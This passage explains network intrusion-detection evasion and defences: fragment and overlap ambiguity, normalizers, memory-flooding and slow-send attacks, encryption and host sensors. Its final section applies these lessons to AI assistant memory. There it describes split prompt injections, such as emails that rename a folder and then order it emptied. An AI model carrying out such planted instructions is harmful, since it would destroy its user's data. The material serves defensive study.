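A machine can close a TCP connection abruptly by sending a reset, but TCP does not guarantee that the reset will arrive, and operating systems differ in which resets they accept. If the normalizer norm deleted its record too early, an attacker could continue a connection that norm could no longer interpret. Norm therefore sends an empty packet after each reset to check whether the connection has closed. A host that still has the connection open replies with an acknowledgement, and one that has closed it replies with a reset. Norm deletes its record only after it receives that reset.

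One part of the start-up problem has no such solution. Each TCP header has a 16-bit field for how much more data the receiver can accept, which limits the value to 65,535. When two machines open a connection, they can agree to multiply this value by a power of two. With a multiplier of 128, a value of 1,000 means 128,000 bytes. Later packets do not repeat the multiplier, so a normalizer that missed the opening exchange cannot tell whether the host will accept data far ahead in the stream.

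Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer the multiplier. The normalizer can save its records somewhere that survives a restart, or it can prevent machines from agreeing on a multiplier. Preventing agreement slows transfers over long, fast links, which need large amounts of data in transit.

Restarts can still break connections in current software. PF, the OpenBSD firewall, can replace a machine's predictable sequence numbers with random ones, but it needs its records to translate between the two. According to the OpenBSD manual, these connections do not recover if PF loses the records, but tools can preserve them when one firewall takes over from another.

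### Speed

Handley and colleagues tested norm on a 1.1 GHz PC that cost less than $1,000, using 100,000 packets recorded at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's internet link. They loaded all the packets into memory, normalized them and wrote the results to another part of memory, so the measurements exclude the time spent receiving and sending packets.

| Test | Packets per second |
|---|---|
| Copying the packets without examining them | 727,270 |
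| Applying all the checks | 101,000 |
| Applying all the checks after duplicating every TCP packet | 60,220 |

The second result equals 397 megabits per second. Handley and colleagues concluded that a version running inside the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. Checking retransmissions reduced the speed by about 40% in an extreme test.

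Norm made 112,308 changes to the 100,000 packets. Only 757 of the changes were to TCP, and most of the others were simple changes to IP headers, such as raising the time to live or clearing the Don't Fragment flag. The recorded traffic was not particularly unusual, so an organisation that turns on all these normalizations should expect them to change a lot of innocent traffic. This makes the damage to traceroute and similar functions more important.

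Watson and colleagues tested their scrubber on a working gigabit network, using programs that requested and served web pages. The scrubber ran inside the FreeBSD operating system on a 733 MHz PC. It was only slightly slower than plain packet forwarding on the same PC, and faster than a Squid web proxy. They also made a slower link drop packets at random, which is a harder test for a device that discards everything after a gap. The scrubbed connections performed about as well as ordinary ones. These results support the estimate for norm, although the scrubber was a different program that concentrated on rebuilding TCP streams.

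### Checking retransmissions with less memory

On a fast link, storing all unacknowledged data takes a lot of memory. To save space, a normalizer can instead store a hash, a short number calculated from the contents of each segment. If a retransmitted segment has the same hash as the original, the contents almost certainly match.

This simple method fails when the sender divides the data differently the second time. If the first segment contained "HELL" and the retransmission contains "HELLO", their hashes will differ even though the overlapping text is the same. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008), in *Efficient and Robust TCP Stream Normalization*, found that 20 to 30% of the retransmissions in their recorded traffic had different boundaries from the original segments. A normalizer that compared hashes segment by segment could not check any of these. Blocking them all would disrupt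 legitimate connections, but allowing them all would let an attacker easily bypass the check.

Vutukuru and colleagues designed a normalizer called RoboNorm that stores only hashes but can detect every inconsistent retransmission, including those with different boundaries. It uses between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory needed to store the data itself. However, a hash cannot be turned back into the original text, so a normalizer with only hashes could not write the first copy over the second to produce "noct".

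### Normalization in current products

Cisco's *About Adaptive Profiles* advises passive installations to reassemble IP traffic according to each host's operating system, and in-path installations to normalize TCP data instead. Russ Combs of Sourcefire explained on Snort's mailing list in January 2012 that, with the in-path setting, Snort would keep the first copy of any repeated data, so it "won't matter how the hosts do reassembly."

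Snort 3 works the same way, according to two pages from the Japanese edition of Cisco's manual. *ストリーム TCPインスペクタ* says that the in-path mode always resolves overlaps in favour of the first copy, and recommends the mode only where Snort can inspect both directions of a connection. *Normalizerインスペクタ* says that the consistency check is on by default and that Snort drops segments it cannot reassemble properly.

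Normalization also lets Snort act earlier. Without it, according to Cisco, Snort waits for the host to acknowledge the packet that completes an attack, and by then the host already has the attack. With TCP data normalization turned on, Snort inspects the data first and drops that packet before it reaches the host. Snort doesn't need the acknowledgement to tell which version the host accepted, because normalization ensures that the host can receive only one.

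If the normalizer is a separate device at the edge of the network, outgoing packets pass the monitor before the normalizer can correct them. An attacker who controls a machine inside the network could then use ambiguous packets to hide an attack on a machine outside it. To prevent this, Handley and colleagues suggested either combining the monitor and normalizer in one device or putting a normalizer on each side of the monitor.

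Snort's consistency setting does not resolve overlapping IP fragments. Combs explained that it applied only to TCP streams, and Cisco's list of normalization options has no equivalent for fragments. OPNsense, an open-source firewall, does handle them. According to its *Normalization*, it reassembles fragments in all traffic by default, while raising the time to live and clearing the Don't Fragment flag are optional. These defaults fit the side effects that Handley and colleagues described, since reassembly does less damage to legitimate functions than the other two changes.

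Zeek has no normalizer. When Shuai asked why in *TCP normalization and reassembly decision*, a developer replied that normalizing traffic would require Zeek to operate in its path, which was not a priority. The developer offered a copy of norm for experiments but said that nobody supported it anymore.

A mistake in a normalizer can interrupt legitimate traffic as well as hide an attack. In *preprocessor normalize_tcp*, the user Amm Snort (2012) reported that if the network lost a connection's opening packet, Snort dropped every further attempt to open that connection. The user reproduced the problem by making a web server ignore the opening packet. TCP normally recovers from such a loss by retrying, so the setting meant to make retransmissions consistent had blocked harmless ones.

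## What does it cost to remember unfinished streams?

A monitor that reassembles traffic has to keep every piece that arrives early until the gap before it is filled, for every host on the network. Its state is the information it keeps about unfinished packets and open connections. Without window scaling, a TCP receiver can accept at most 65,535 bytes beyond what it has acknowledged, so a sender who withholds one byte can leave almost 64 kilobytes waiting. If a million connections did this, the monitor would need 1,000,000 × 65,535 bytes, or about 65.5 gigabytes, while each host would store only the data for its own connections.

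Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006) report in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* that many vendors of in-path devices advertised support for a million connections, so the figure is realistic. It is this high because a device cannot quickly discard a quiet connection when the rest of an attack may arrive much later. They put the smallest useful record at 128 bits per connection, or 16 megabytes for a million, and guess that a device that also normalizes traffic keeps at least ten times as much. An attacker can try to push the monitor's memory use from those 160 megabytes towards the 65 gigabytes.

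### Flooding the monitor

An attacker can fill the monitor's memory with fragments of packets that never arrive in full, TCP data that follows a gap, or new connections. Hosts also face such floods, but Ptacek and Newsham argue that a monitor is more exposed than any single host because it has to imitate all of them at once. It also reads packets addressed to machines that do not exist, which use no resources on the real hosts.

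A flood can use up processing time as well as memory. Many systems of the 1990s kept each packet's fragments in an ordered list and searched it from the start whenever another fragment arrived. The largest possible packet can be cut into about 8,190 fragments of 8 bytes each. If each new fragment has to be compared with all the earlier ones, that packet takes 8,190 × 8,189 / 2, or about 33.5 million, comparisons. Once a passive monitor falls behind, the operating system's buffer fills and captured packets are lost before the monitor reads them.

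Handley and colleagues measured this effect on their normalizer, norm. They cut their recorded traffic into about three million fragments averaging 36 bytes, then shuffled the fragments over longer and longer stretches.

| Length of the shuffled stretch (packets) | Fragments handled per second | Megabits per second | Incomplete packets held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299,670 | 86 | 70 |
| 500 | 245,640 | 70 | 133 |
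| 1,000 | 202,200 | 58 | 211 |
| 2,000 | 144,870 | 41 | 335 |

Norm processed the same traffic at 397 megabits per second before it was fragmented. Even the worst case left only 335 incomplete packets in memory, so the flood affected speed far more than memory use. A slow normalizer delays traffic but does not let ambiguous packets through.

### When to discard a connection

The monitor can free a connection's memory when the connection closes, but TCP sets no limit on how long an open connection may stay idle. If the monitor kept every record until the connection closed, an attacker could exhaust its memory by opening connections and leaving them idle. If an attacker opens 1,000 connections a second, a monitor that deletes idle connections after five minutes has to hold 300,000 extra records, and one that waits an hour has to hold 3.6 million.

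A time limit on records lets an attacker evade the monitor by sending data slowly. The attacker sends "GET /cgi-bin/p", waits until the monitor has deleted its record, and then sends "hf?". The host still has the connection open and reads the whole request, but the monitor no longer has a record of the first part and misses the signature. Ptacek and Newsham call this the "Sneakers" attack, after the film. The attacker may not have to wait for the time limit, because a flood of other connections can force the monitor to delete older records early.

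Keeping a record too long causes a different error. A client can close a connection and open another with the same addresses and port numbers but new sequence numbers. If the monitor still has the old record, it may reject everything on the new connection as out of sequence. According to Ptacek and Newsham, an attacker needs only an ordinary Telnet program to do this.

The messages that close a connection help only partly. In an orderly close, each side announces that it has finished, and the other acknowledges it. An attacker outside the network cannot fake the server's half of this exchange if the network blocks forged packets. Resets are less reliable, so norm checks each one by sending an empty packet. Neither helps with a connection that stays open and silent, so the monitor still needs a time limit, and a patient attacker can outlast any practical limit.

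### Discarding data safely

Handley and colleagues protect norm against fragment floods by capping the memory for fragments and discarding the oldest ones when it is full. Fragments of one packet usually arrive close together, so the oldest incomplete packet is the least likely to be completed. An attacker has to send fragments at a very high rate to push out legitimate ones, and an occasional loss is acceptable because IP doesn't guarantee delivery.

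This rule is safe because norm holds fragments back until the packet is complete, so the host never receives the fragments that norm discards. A passive monitor using the same rule could be evaded.

For TCP, norm monitors its memory use and normally creates whatever records it needs. When memory use suggests an attack, it creates a record only after a machine inside the network has sent something on that connection. If an attacker sends 100,000 opening requests a second and the server answers 2,000 of them, norm creates 2,000 records. When data arrives from outside on an unknown connection, norm applies the same rule by sending the empty test packets it uses after a restart. If memory still runs short, norm can shut down connections that are making no progress.

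These measures protect norm and the monitor from the flood, but not the hosts. They also rest on the assumption that an outsider will find it hard to keep many connections active without help from inside. But a public web server accepts connections from anyone, and an attacker who controls thousands of machines can open real connections from all of them.

### A buffer that survives an attack

*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) describes an in-path device designed for this case. At the time, Bro stored out-of-order data until it ran out of memory and failed.

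The study first measured how much out-of-order data legitimate traffic produces, using recordings from two universities, a research laboratory, a supercomputer centre and a company with a congested internet link. Between 2% and 19% of connections had at least one gap, depending on the recording. Most gaps closed within a hundredth of a second, which suggests that the packets had arrived out of order rather than been lost. The largest recording, from a Munich network with about 50,000 hosts, contained 5.6 million connections and never needed more than 560 kilobytes of buffer.

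Some of the other recordings lasted only five minutes and left out connections already open, so their gap counts are probably too low. The Munich recording had neither fault and mostly agreed with the rest, though it had more gaps open at once.

At least 95% of the connections with gaps had only one at a time. (An extreme exception had 85, because a web server had sent one item as a burst of several hundred six-byte pieces and the network lost many of them.) An outside machine rarely had gaps on two connections at once. Dharmapurikar and Paxson turned these regularities into limits:

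- Each connection may have one gap. The device drops a packet that would open another, and the sender has to transmit it again.
- Each connection may store a limited amount of data after its gap. They used 25 kilobytes in their calculations, which was enough for about 95% of gaps.
- Each outside machine may have only one connection with a gap.

An attacker now needs a separate machine for every 25 kilobytes of buffer they want to fill. A 512-megabyte buffer divided into 2-kilobyte pages has 262,144 pages. Each attacking machine can fill at most about 13 pages, so filling the buffer takes roughly 20,000 machines. With fewer machines, legitimate connections that keep to the limits lose nothing.

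When the buffer is full, the device removes a page chosen at random. A fixed rule, such as always removing the oldest page, would let an attacker work out how to protect the attacking pages. With a random choice, the chance of removing legitimate data equals its share of the buffer. If legitimate connections hold 30 kilobytes, they occupy 15 of the 262,144 pages, so about one removal in 17,500 affects them.

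The device must also make sure that the host has not already received the data it discards. If the device forwards an out-of-order packet and then deletes its own copy without inspecting it, an attacker could later fill the gap and complete an attack that the device has not fully inspected, so the device would have to terminate the connection to be safe. Holding back every out-of-order packet would avoid this but slow recovery from ordinary losses, because a TCP sender retransmits quickly only after three duplicate acknowledgements, and the receiver sends one for each out-of-order packet that arrives.

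Dharmapurikar and Paxson have the device hold back the first two packets after a gap and release them when a third arrives. If the device discards a connection's data when only one or two packets are stored, the sender retransmits them because the host never received them. If it discards three or more, it also terminates the connection. At least 85% of gaps had fewer than three packets waiting, so they estimate that at most 15% of removals of legitimate data would end a connection.

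They calculate that an attacker would need more than 100,000 machines, each sending 10 megabits per second, to end more than 100 legitimate connections a second. Together those machines would send a terabit per second, and most of the links in the study carried one gigabit, so the flood would cut off the site long before the buffer rules mattered. A better measure of the design's strength is the number of machines needed to fill the buffer, which is 20,000, or about 5,000 with a 128-megabyte buffer.

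The limit for each outside machine also counts everyone who shares an address as one machine. If two of them have gaps at the same moment, the device will drop packets from one. In the recordings, at most 0.5% of gaps coincided with a gap on another connection from the same outside host.

Legitimate traffic needed less than a megabyte of memory, while the calculations assume up to 512 megabytes. Dharmapurikar and Paxson say that if they had studied only legitimate traffic, they would have chosen a small, fast type of memory that an attacker could easily fill.

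### Reassembling only suspicious connections

Varghese and colleagues, who worked at Cisco, tried to avoid reassembling most connections at all. Their method, Split-Detect, has a fast part that examines all traffic and a slow part that fully reassembles a small share of it. It cuts each signature into pieces, and the fast part looks for the pieces in individual packets. Their example is "ATTACK SIGNATURE", cut into four:

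| Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTA | CK S | IGNA | TURE |

If a packet contains a whole piece, the fast part sends the rest of the connection to the slow part. To prevent this, an attacker has to split every piece. A packet between two splits can then contain at most the last three bytes of one piece and the first three of the next. Four splits therefore leave three packets of at most six bytes each. The first and last packets can be any size.

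Small packets are common in legitimate traffic, so the fast part counts only suspicious patterns of them. The count starts at one on a connection's first small packet. It rises when another small packet follows within the length of a signature, or when data has arrived out of order since the previous small packet. For a signature split into four pieces, the connection moves to the slow part when the count reaches three. The slow part has already received copies of the connection's small packets. Simpler rules failed. For example, if the fast part looked only for several small packets in a row, an attacker could separate them with large decoys that expire before reaching the host. Several early versions of the method had flaws, and Varghese and colleagues wrote a proof to show that the final version did not.

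The proof requires three conditions:

- **Hosts must reject contradictory data.** If two TCP segments disagree about the same bytes, the host must not pass data from both to the program. Otherwise an attacker could use overlaps to split a signature into single bytes without sending any small packets.
- **The slow part must act on an incomplete match.** The start and end of the signature can travel in large packets that attract no attention, so the slow part searches for "CK SIGNA" and blocks the connection if it finds it.
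- **Signatures must have a fixed length.** The method handles exact strings and simple patterns, such as a choice between two letters. With some extensions, Varghese and colleagues estimated that it could cover 60 to 80% of the rules in two existing collections.

When Aubard and colleagues tested FreeBSD and Linux, both combined parts of conflicting segments, so neither met the condition about contradictory data. IP fragments are less of an obstacle, because they were rare enough in the recorded traffic that the fast part could send them all to the slow part.

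Varghese and colleagues simulated the method on recorded traffic from four networks, with 30-byte signatures in five pieces.

| Network | Connections the fast part had to track | Bytes sent to the slow part |
|---|---|---|
| Internet backbone link | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Large company | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| University of Florida | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Lawrence Berkeley laboratory | 20.9% | 3.1% |

If the fast part tracks 5% of a million connections at 150 bits each, it needs 7.5 megabits, or less than one megabyte, which fits on a single chip. At the Berkeley laboratory's 21%, it would need about four times as much. The slow part would handle roughly a tenth of the traffic, so a device on a 20-gigabit link could use a slow part that runs at two gigabits per second.

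These savings are somewhat optimistic, because the simulation contained no actual signature pieces. In real use, innocent text would sometimes match a piece. For example, many email connections begin with "HELO", and a signature with that piece would send all of them to the slow part.

The simulation also deleted a connection's record after two minutes without a packet, which the proof does not account for. An attacker who paused for longer between small packets would reset the count each time, so the method that avoids most of the burden of reassembly remains vulnerable to the "Sneakers" attack unless it keeps its records much longer. Flooding also remains possible, because when the fast part runs out of memory, it sends every new connection with a small packet to the slow part, which was built for a tenth of the traffic.

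### Memory limits in Suricata

Suricata has separate memory limits for different kinds of state. The default responses in the table come from Suricata's manual and apply when Suricata is in the traffic's path. The sizes are examples that administrators can change. Those for TCP come from Suricata's tuning guide, and the other two come from a configuration file on the bug tracker of OISF, the foundation that develops Suricata.

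| What the limit covers | Example size | Response when full |
|---|---|---|
| Records of all connections | 128 MB | Drops the packet, if it cannot free an old record |
| Additional records for TCP connections | 64 MB | Drops the whole connection |
| TCP data for reassembly | 256 MB | Drops the whole connection |
| IP fragments | 32 MB | Drops the packet |

At 64 kilobytes each, 4,096 connections would fill the 256 megabytes allowed for TCP data. In passive mode Suricata cannot hold the traffic back, so filling the memory may let an attack through.

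The tuning guide's example also stops reassembling each stream after its first megabyte. This keeps long downloads from using up the monitor's resources, but a signature that needs reassembled data will miss an attack that comes later in the stream. The limit is easy to remove by accident. Antoine pointed out in *conf*, an entry on Suricata's bug tracker, that Suricata reassembles streams without any limit if the configuration file omits the setting.

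Setting Suricata to drop only packets, rather than connections, can still cause it to drop whole connections. If it drops the packet that opens a connection because its memory is full, it may treat the packets that follow as part of a connection already under way. With the default settings for in-path use, it then drops that entire connection. According to the manual, this can happen with any of the four limits.

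## What remains possible when traffic is encrypted or the check moves to the receiving machine?

If a browser sends "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" over an encrypted connection, a monitor can capture every segment, put them in the right order and still find no match. Only the browser and the server have the keys to read the encrypted request, so an attacker doesn't need to split it to hide it from the monitor.

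Most web traffic now uses HTTPS, the secure form of the web's protocol, which uses Transport Layer Security (TLS) to encrypt what the browser and server exchange. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has changed little since. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) gives a similar figure, 95.10% of requests, for July to September 2026. That figure includes requests from both people and automated programs, and comes from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites.

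Private sites, such as a company's internal pages, are the largest source of unencrypted page loads in Chrome. Many networks use the same private addresses, so no certificate authority can verify who owns one. A monitor inside an organisation may therefore be able to read unencrypted page loads, which have almost disappeared at the internet boundary.

### What stays visible

A TLS connection begins with a message called the ClientHello, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and names the site it wants. According to *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Bortzmeyer, 2026), browsers have sent this name unencrypted because the server needs it to choose the right certificate, and the two sides have not yet agreed on any keys. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the rest of the exchange, including the certificate, once the server has sent its first reply.

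QUIC, which replaces TCP in HTTP/3, hides more from a monitor. HTTP/3 is the newest version of HTTP and carried 20.17% of requests in TechnologyChecker's figures. QUIC handles ordering and retransmission itself and encrypts the numbers it uses for them, so a monitor can neither read the stream nor put it in order after the opening packets. The monitor can still read the ClientHello, because anyone who captures those opening packets can work out the keys that protect them.

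| Information | TLS 1.3 over TCP | QUIC |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, port numbers, packet sizes and timing | Visible | Visible |
| Positions of data in the stream, and acknowledgements | Visible | Encrypted |
| Site name in the ClientHello | Visible | Readable with some work |
| Server's certificate | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Requests and replies | Encrypted | Encrypted |

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard published in March 2026, can also hide the site name. The browser encrypts the real ClientHello with the server's public key, which it normally gets from the Domain Name System (DNS), the system that translates site names into addresses. An outer ClientHello stays readable, but it can carry a general name shared by many sites. The server's address or an unencrypted DNS query may still reveal which site the user wanted.

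### Opening messages that no longer fit in one packet

The ClientHello is one of the few parts of an encrypted connection that a monitor can still usefully reassemble, and it has recently grown. It contains a key share, the browser's contribution to the key the two sides will use. With X25519, the usual method, the key share takes 32 bytes. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break X25519, so browsers now combine it with a method designed to resist that attack. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) gives the size of the combined key share as 1,216 bytes. A TCP segment on ordinary Ethernet carries at most 1,460 bytes, which leaves 244 for the rest of the ClientHello. That is usually too little, so TCP splits the message into two segments.

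TLS has always allowed a ClientHello to arrive in pieces, but this was once so rare that many products relied on receiving it whole. *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025) gives the example of a server that receives "Client H-", decides the message is malformed and closes the connection before "-ello" arrives. Some faulty servers read from the connection only once. TCP has never guaranteed that one read will return a whole message, and a participant in the mailing-list thread *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello* pointed out that every program using TCP has to be prepared to keep reading.

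Security devices had similar faults. A firewall from Versa Networks that decrypted TLS traffic dropped connections when the parts of a split ClientHello arrived out of order. Until the company released a fix in March 2025, its workaround was to turn off the new key exchange in the browser. Load balancers from F5, which distribute connections among several servers, could not complete a QUIC connection if the ClientHello took more than one packet. That fault dates from 2019, before the new key shares were common.

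Suricata also had trouble with QUIC, which carries the ClientHello in CRYPTO frames that can be spread over several packets and arrive in any order. According to OISF's bug tracker, a split ClientHello put Suricata's QUIC parser into an error state, and Suricata then blocked the connection if it was in the traffic's path. The bug report concluded that the real solution was to reassemble the frames. TLS can also divide a handshake message among several records. Tedesco reported in *TLS Handshake Fragments not Reassembled* that Suricata did not join these, which allowed traffic to evade rules about TLS. The developers have since closed that report. A monitor may therefore have to reassemble IP fragments, TCP segments and TLS records before it can read a site name.

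Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that in a 2018 experiment with Google, larger key shares broke connections for a small but significant fraction of users. Chrome turned on the new key exchange by default for desktop computers only in March 2024. Cloudflare estimates that the rollout could have begun about five years earlier without these faults.

By 2025 the faults were uncommon. Ahmad and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 0.34% of servers failed, though that figure covers failures of every kind. Cloudflare scanned its customers' own servers and found that sending the large key share first would break 0.05% of connections. That was still too many for Cloudflare to send it first by default. It now tests each server beforehand, and in May 2026 it added a check for split ClientHello failures to its public testing tool.

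These figures probably miss many faults in passive monitors. When a firewall mishandles a split ClientHello, the connection breaks and somebody complains, but when a passive monitor makes the same mistake, it loses the site name and the connection continues.

### When splitting becomes normal

A rule that treated every split ClientHello as suspicious might have caused few false alarms in 2018, but post-quantum encryption has since made split ClientHellos common. According to TechnologyChecker, 57.30% of requests to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.04% a year earlier. InfoQ (2026) reported a share of over 60% in March for human traffic alone. One connection can carry many requests, so these figures do not give the exact share of connections that open with a split message. But all major browsers send the large post-quantum key share in the ClientHello.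 If a site received 100,000 connections a day and only half opened with a split ClientHello, the rule would raise about 50,000 alerts.

Handley and colleagues had objected that legitimate traffic contains many harmless oddities. Here, browser updates made a rare event common in about two years, without any change in what attackers do. Other warning signs are less affected. A sender using a larger key share has no reason to transmit two conflicting versions of the same bytes, and normally produces one full segment and a remainder, not a long run of tiny pieces.

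### Decrypting the traffic on the way

A proxy can give the monitor readable text by acting as the endpoint of the encrypted connection, inspecting the decrypted data and encrypting it again for the next machine. Cloudflare relays traffic this way, with one secure connection to the visitor and another to the website's server. Each has its own handshake and keys, although the visitor sees what looks like a single connection.

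An organisation can do the same in front of its own servers if the proxy holds their certificates. Inspecting employees' connections to outside sites is more intrusive. The proxy must present its own certificate in place of the real site's, and the organisation must configure every machine to accept it. Phones and other devices it does not manage will usually reject that certificate.

Like any full proxy, a decrypting proxy also removes conflicts between overlapping segments. But it has to decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic, and holding everyone's traffic in readable form makes it a valuable target. The additional code can also have faults. One Cisco advisory describes a vulnerability that affected the company's firewalls only if they ran Snort 3 and had TLS 1.3 decryption turned on.

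### Working from metadata

A monitor can instead leave the traffic encrypted and analyse its metadata, such as addresses, packet sizes, timing and the readable parts of the handshake. Suricata's *Quic Keywords* lists rules that match the QUIC version and, for earlier versions, a fingerprint calculated from the handshake. A fingerprint can help identify the software that opened the connection, but not what it requested.

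Metadata is most useful when an attack changes the pattern of communication. *Security Monitoring and Alert Correlation*, a dissertation from the University of Hamburg, describes detectors that combine connection records from across a network to find some distributed attacks even when the monitor's view is restricted. A single malicious request is much harder to find. "GET /cgi-bin/phf?" and "GET /cgi-bin/abc?" have the same length, so they can produce encrypted packets of the same size, and reassembling the stream would not help the monitor tell them apart.

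### Reading the data after the host has assembled it

Vigna and Kruegel (2005), in *Host-based Intrusion Detection*, define host-based systems as those that analyse records produced by the operating system or by applications. Such a sensor can read data after the host has reassembled and decrypted it. When "00CK" and "ATTA" overlap, the sensor reads whichever result the program received, "ATTACK" or "AT00CK", without a table of reassembly policies. Packets that expire before reaching the host never appear in that data.

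Where in the network stack a sensor reads data matters more than which machine it runs on. A program that captures raw packets on the receiving host still has to reassemble them, and can make the same mistakes as a monitor elsewhere.

Handley and colleagues considered host-based detection in 2001 and set it aside because it gives up the main advantage of network monitoring, which is that a few monitors can cheaply cover an entire site. They also expected sensors on every host to be difficult to install and manage. Four years later, Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues tried a compromise in which a few important servers reported to a central monitor (*Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context*).

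They connected the Apache web server to Bro. For each request, Apache sent Bro the addresses and port numbers, the original request, the web address (URL) as Apache had interpreted it, the name of the file it served and its reply code. Bro searched Apache's version of the URL for attacks. When Bro could also extract the URL from the captured packets, it raised an alert if the two versions differed. Because the servers only reported what they had done, administrators could change the detection rules in Bro without modifying the servers.

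The system ran for two weeks on two web servers at the Technical University of Munich, which together handled 25,000 to 36,000 requests a day. Bro could find attacks in encrypted sessions because Apache reported the requests after decrypting them. It could also match signatures without decoding web traffic itself, a task that can multiply a monitor's processor use by four to six.

Comparing URLs produced some harmless mismatches. For example, Apache might expand "/foo/bar/" to "/foo/bar/index.html", so Bro needed a list of such rules to avoid false alarms. Most of the remaining mismatches came from outsiders checking whether the server would relay their traffic to other sites, and the rest didn't matter for security.

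In a separate laboratory test, Dreger and colleagues used three tools that disguise URLs. Apache and Bro handled nearly all the requests consistently, and the few differences were easy to explain. For instance, Apache simplified "/foo/./bar/" to "/foo/bar/", while Bro left it unchanged. The tools altered the text of requests, not the arrangement of packets, so the test is only indirect evidence about overlapping segments. The reason to expect the sensor to handle those correctly is that it reads the data after reassembly.

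Dreger and colleagues also suggested, but did not build, a sensor in the host's network software, which would cover every application at once. To save bandwidth, the host could send the monitor a checksum of each reassembled stream. If the host had read "ATTACK" and the monitor "AT00CK", the checksums would differ.

### What the host sensor costs

Reporting each request added about 300 microseconds to a processing time of around 2 milliseconds, or 15%. The reports averaged 455 bytes. At 2,000 requests a second, that comes to about 7.3 megabits per second. (The paper gives a figure of under 1 megabit, apparently because it confused bits with bytes.)

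An overloaded monitor did not slow the web server down, because Apache kept a queue of up to 1,000 reports and discarded the oldest when the queue was full. Discarded reports never reach Bro, so an attacker might be able to hide a malicious request by following it with a flood of harmless ones that pushes its report out of the queue.

Dreger and colleagues left open whether the method would scale to many servers, since more varied configurations could produce many more harmless mismatches. Paxson, one of the four researchers, wrote on a mailing list in 2007 that having hosts and monitors cooperate was another way to address evasion, but he still leaned towards normalizing traffic.

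Host sensors also leave gaps in coverage. Many printers and embedded devices cannot run a sensor, and no host will report packets sent to an unused address, although such packets can reveal an attacker searching the network. Sensors on the same host can also differ in what they detect. Almgren and Lindqvist (2007) analysed attacks on web servers and found that some left no trace in certain data sources. A sensor that reads only the server's log will miss an attack that appears only in the operating system's records.

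A host sensor also depends on the machine it protects, so an attacker who takes control of that machine can turn the sensor off or make it send false reports. Reports sent to another machine before the takeover are safe from later tampering. In Dreger and colleagues' design, however, each report included the reply code, so Apache could not send the report until that code was determined. An attack that seized the server before then might never be reported. If the traffic was unencrypted, Bro could still detect a request in the packets that the server had not reported, but when traffic is encrypted, Bro cannot read the requests and must rely on the server's reports.

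## Which of these lessons carry over to screening an AI assistant's memory?

Encryption now defeats many network monitors, but it is less of an obstacle to screening an AI assistant's memory because the developer can usually read everything the assistant stores. The older problem of fragmentation remains, since some harm appears only when separate pieces are combined.

### The path of a memory entry

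An entry in an AI assistant's memory typically passes through six stages. In this example, an assistant learns that its user calls an archive folder "the attic".

| Stage | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A language model picks out what may be useful later | It notes the nickname from a long conversation |
| Screening | A check accepts or rejects the candidate entry | It accepts the nickname as harmless |
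| Storage | The system saves the entry in a searchable form | It files the nickname with other notes |
| Summarising | The system may shorten, merge or link entries | It merges the nickname into a note about folders |
| Retrieval | A search finds the entries closest in meaning to a new request | The user asks for Friday's chores |
| Placement in the prompt | The system adds those entries to the text the model receives | The model reads the nickname beside a Friday instruction |

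Many systems don't screen memory. Others screen the original text before extraction, the candidate entry before storage, or the entries that a search retrieves. The search itself offers no protection, because it ranks entries by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted, as Bhowmik notes in *The Price of Safety* (2026).

An attacker doesn't need access to the store. Assistants read emails, documents and web pages from outside, and may save what they find there.

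### Attacks in one piece and in several

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant will read. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways these attacks differ. One, called fragmentation, is whether the attacker's text arrives in one piece or several.

In a single-payload attack, one piece of text specifies the whole attack, even if the assistant needs many steps to carry it out. For example, an email might tell the assistant to empty the archive folder every Friday. A multi-payload attack needs complementary instructions or data from several pieces of text, which the assistant may read together or in successive interactions. The attacker might nickname the archive folder "the attic" in one email and, in another, tell the assistant to empty the attic every Friday.

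Chang and colleagues point out that defences that inspect each input separately may miss a multi-payload attack, because each piece can be harmless alone. Detecting one may require linking information across sources and remembering earlier interactions, much as a network monitor has to keep state. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on deployed assistants, and one of the six publicly documented cases Chang and colleagues examined was multi-payload.

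Existing tests rarely cover attacks split into several pieces. Chang and colleagues describe only one of the nine benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) in the study, StepJack, as multi-payload, and it tests assistants that operate a graphical interface, not stored memory. Two others, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo, test memory, but with attacks that arrive in one piece.

Chang and colleagues also counted which pairs of categories the benchmarks test. Each of their nine dimensions has two categories, so there are 36 pairs of dimensions and 36 × 4 = 144 pairs of categories. The nine benchmarks together leave 19 of the 144 (13%) untested, including 15 of the 36 (42%) that combine two less common categories. A defence can therefore score well on many benchmarks without ever being tested on an attack split across memory entries.

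The five lessons are inferences by analogy from network monitoring, and the evidence for each comes from the studies of memory systems and defences below, which did not set out to test the comparison with packets. Two other works come close to making that comparison. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes "payload splitting" and even refers to the pieces being "reassembled", without mentioning networks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) borrows seven detection techniques from other fields, including decoys from network security, but not stream reassembly.

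### What screening one entry at a time achieves

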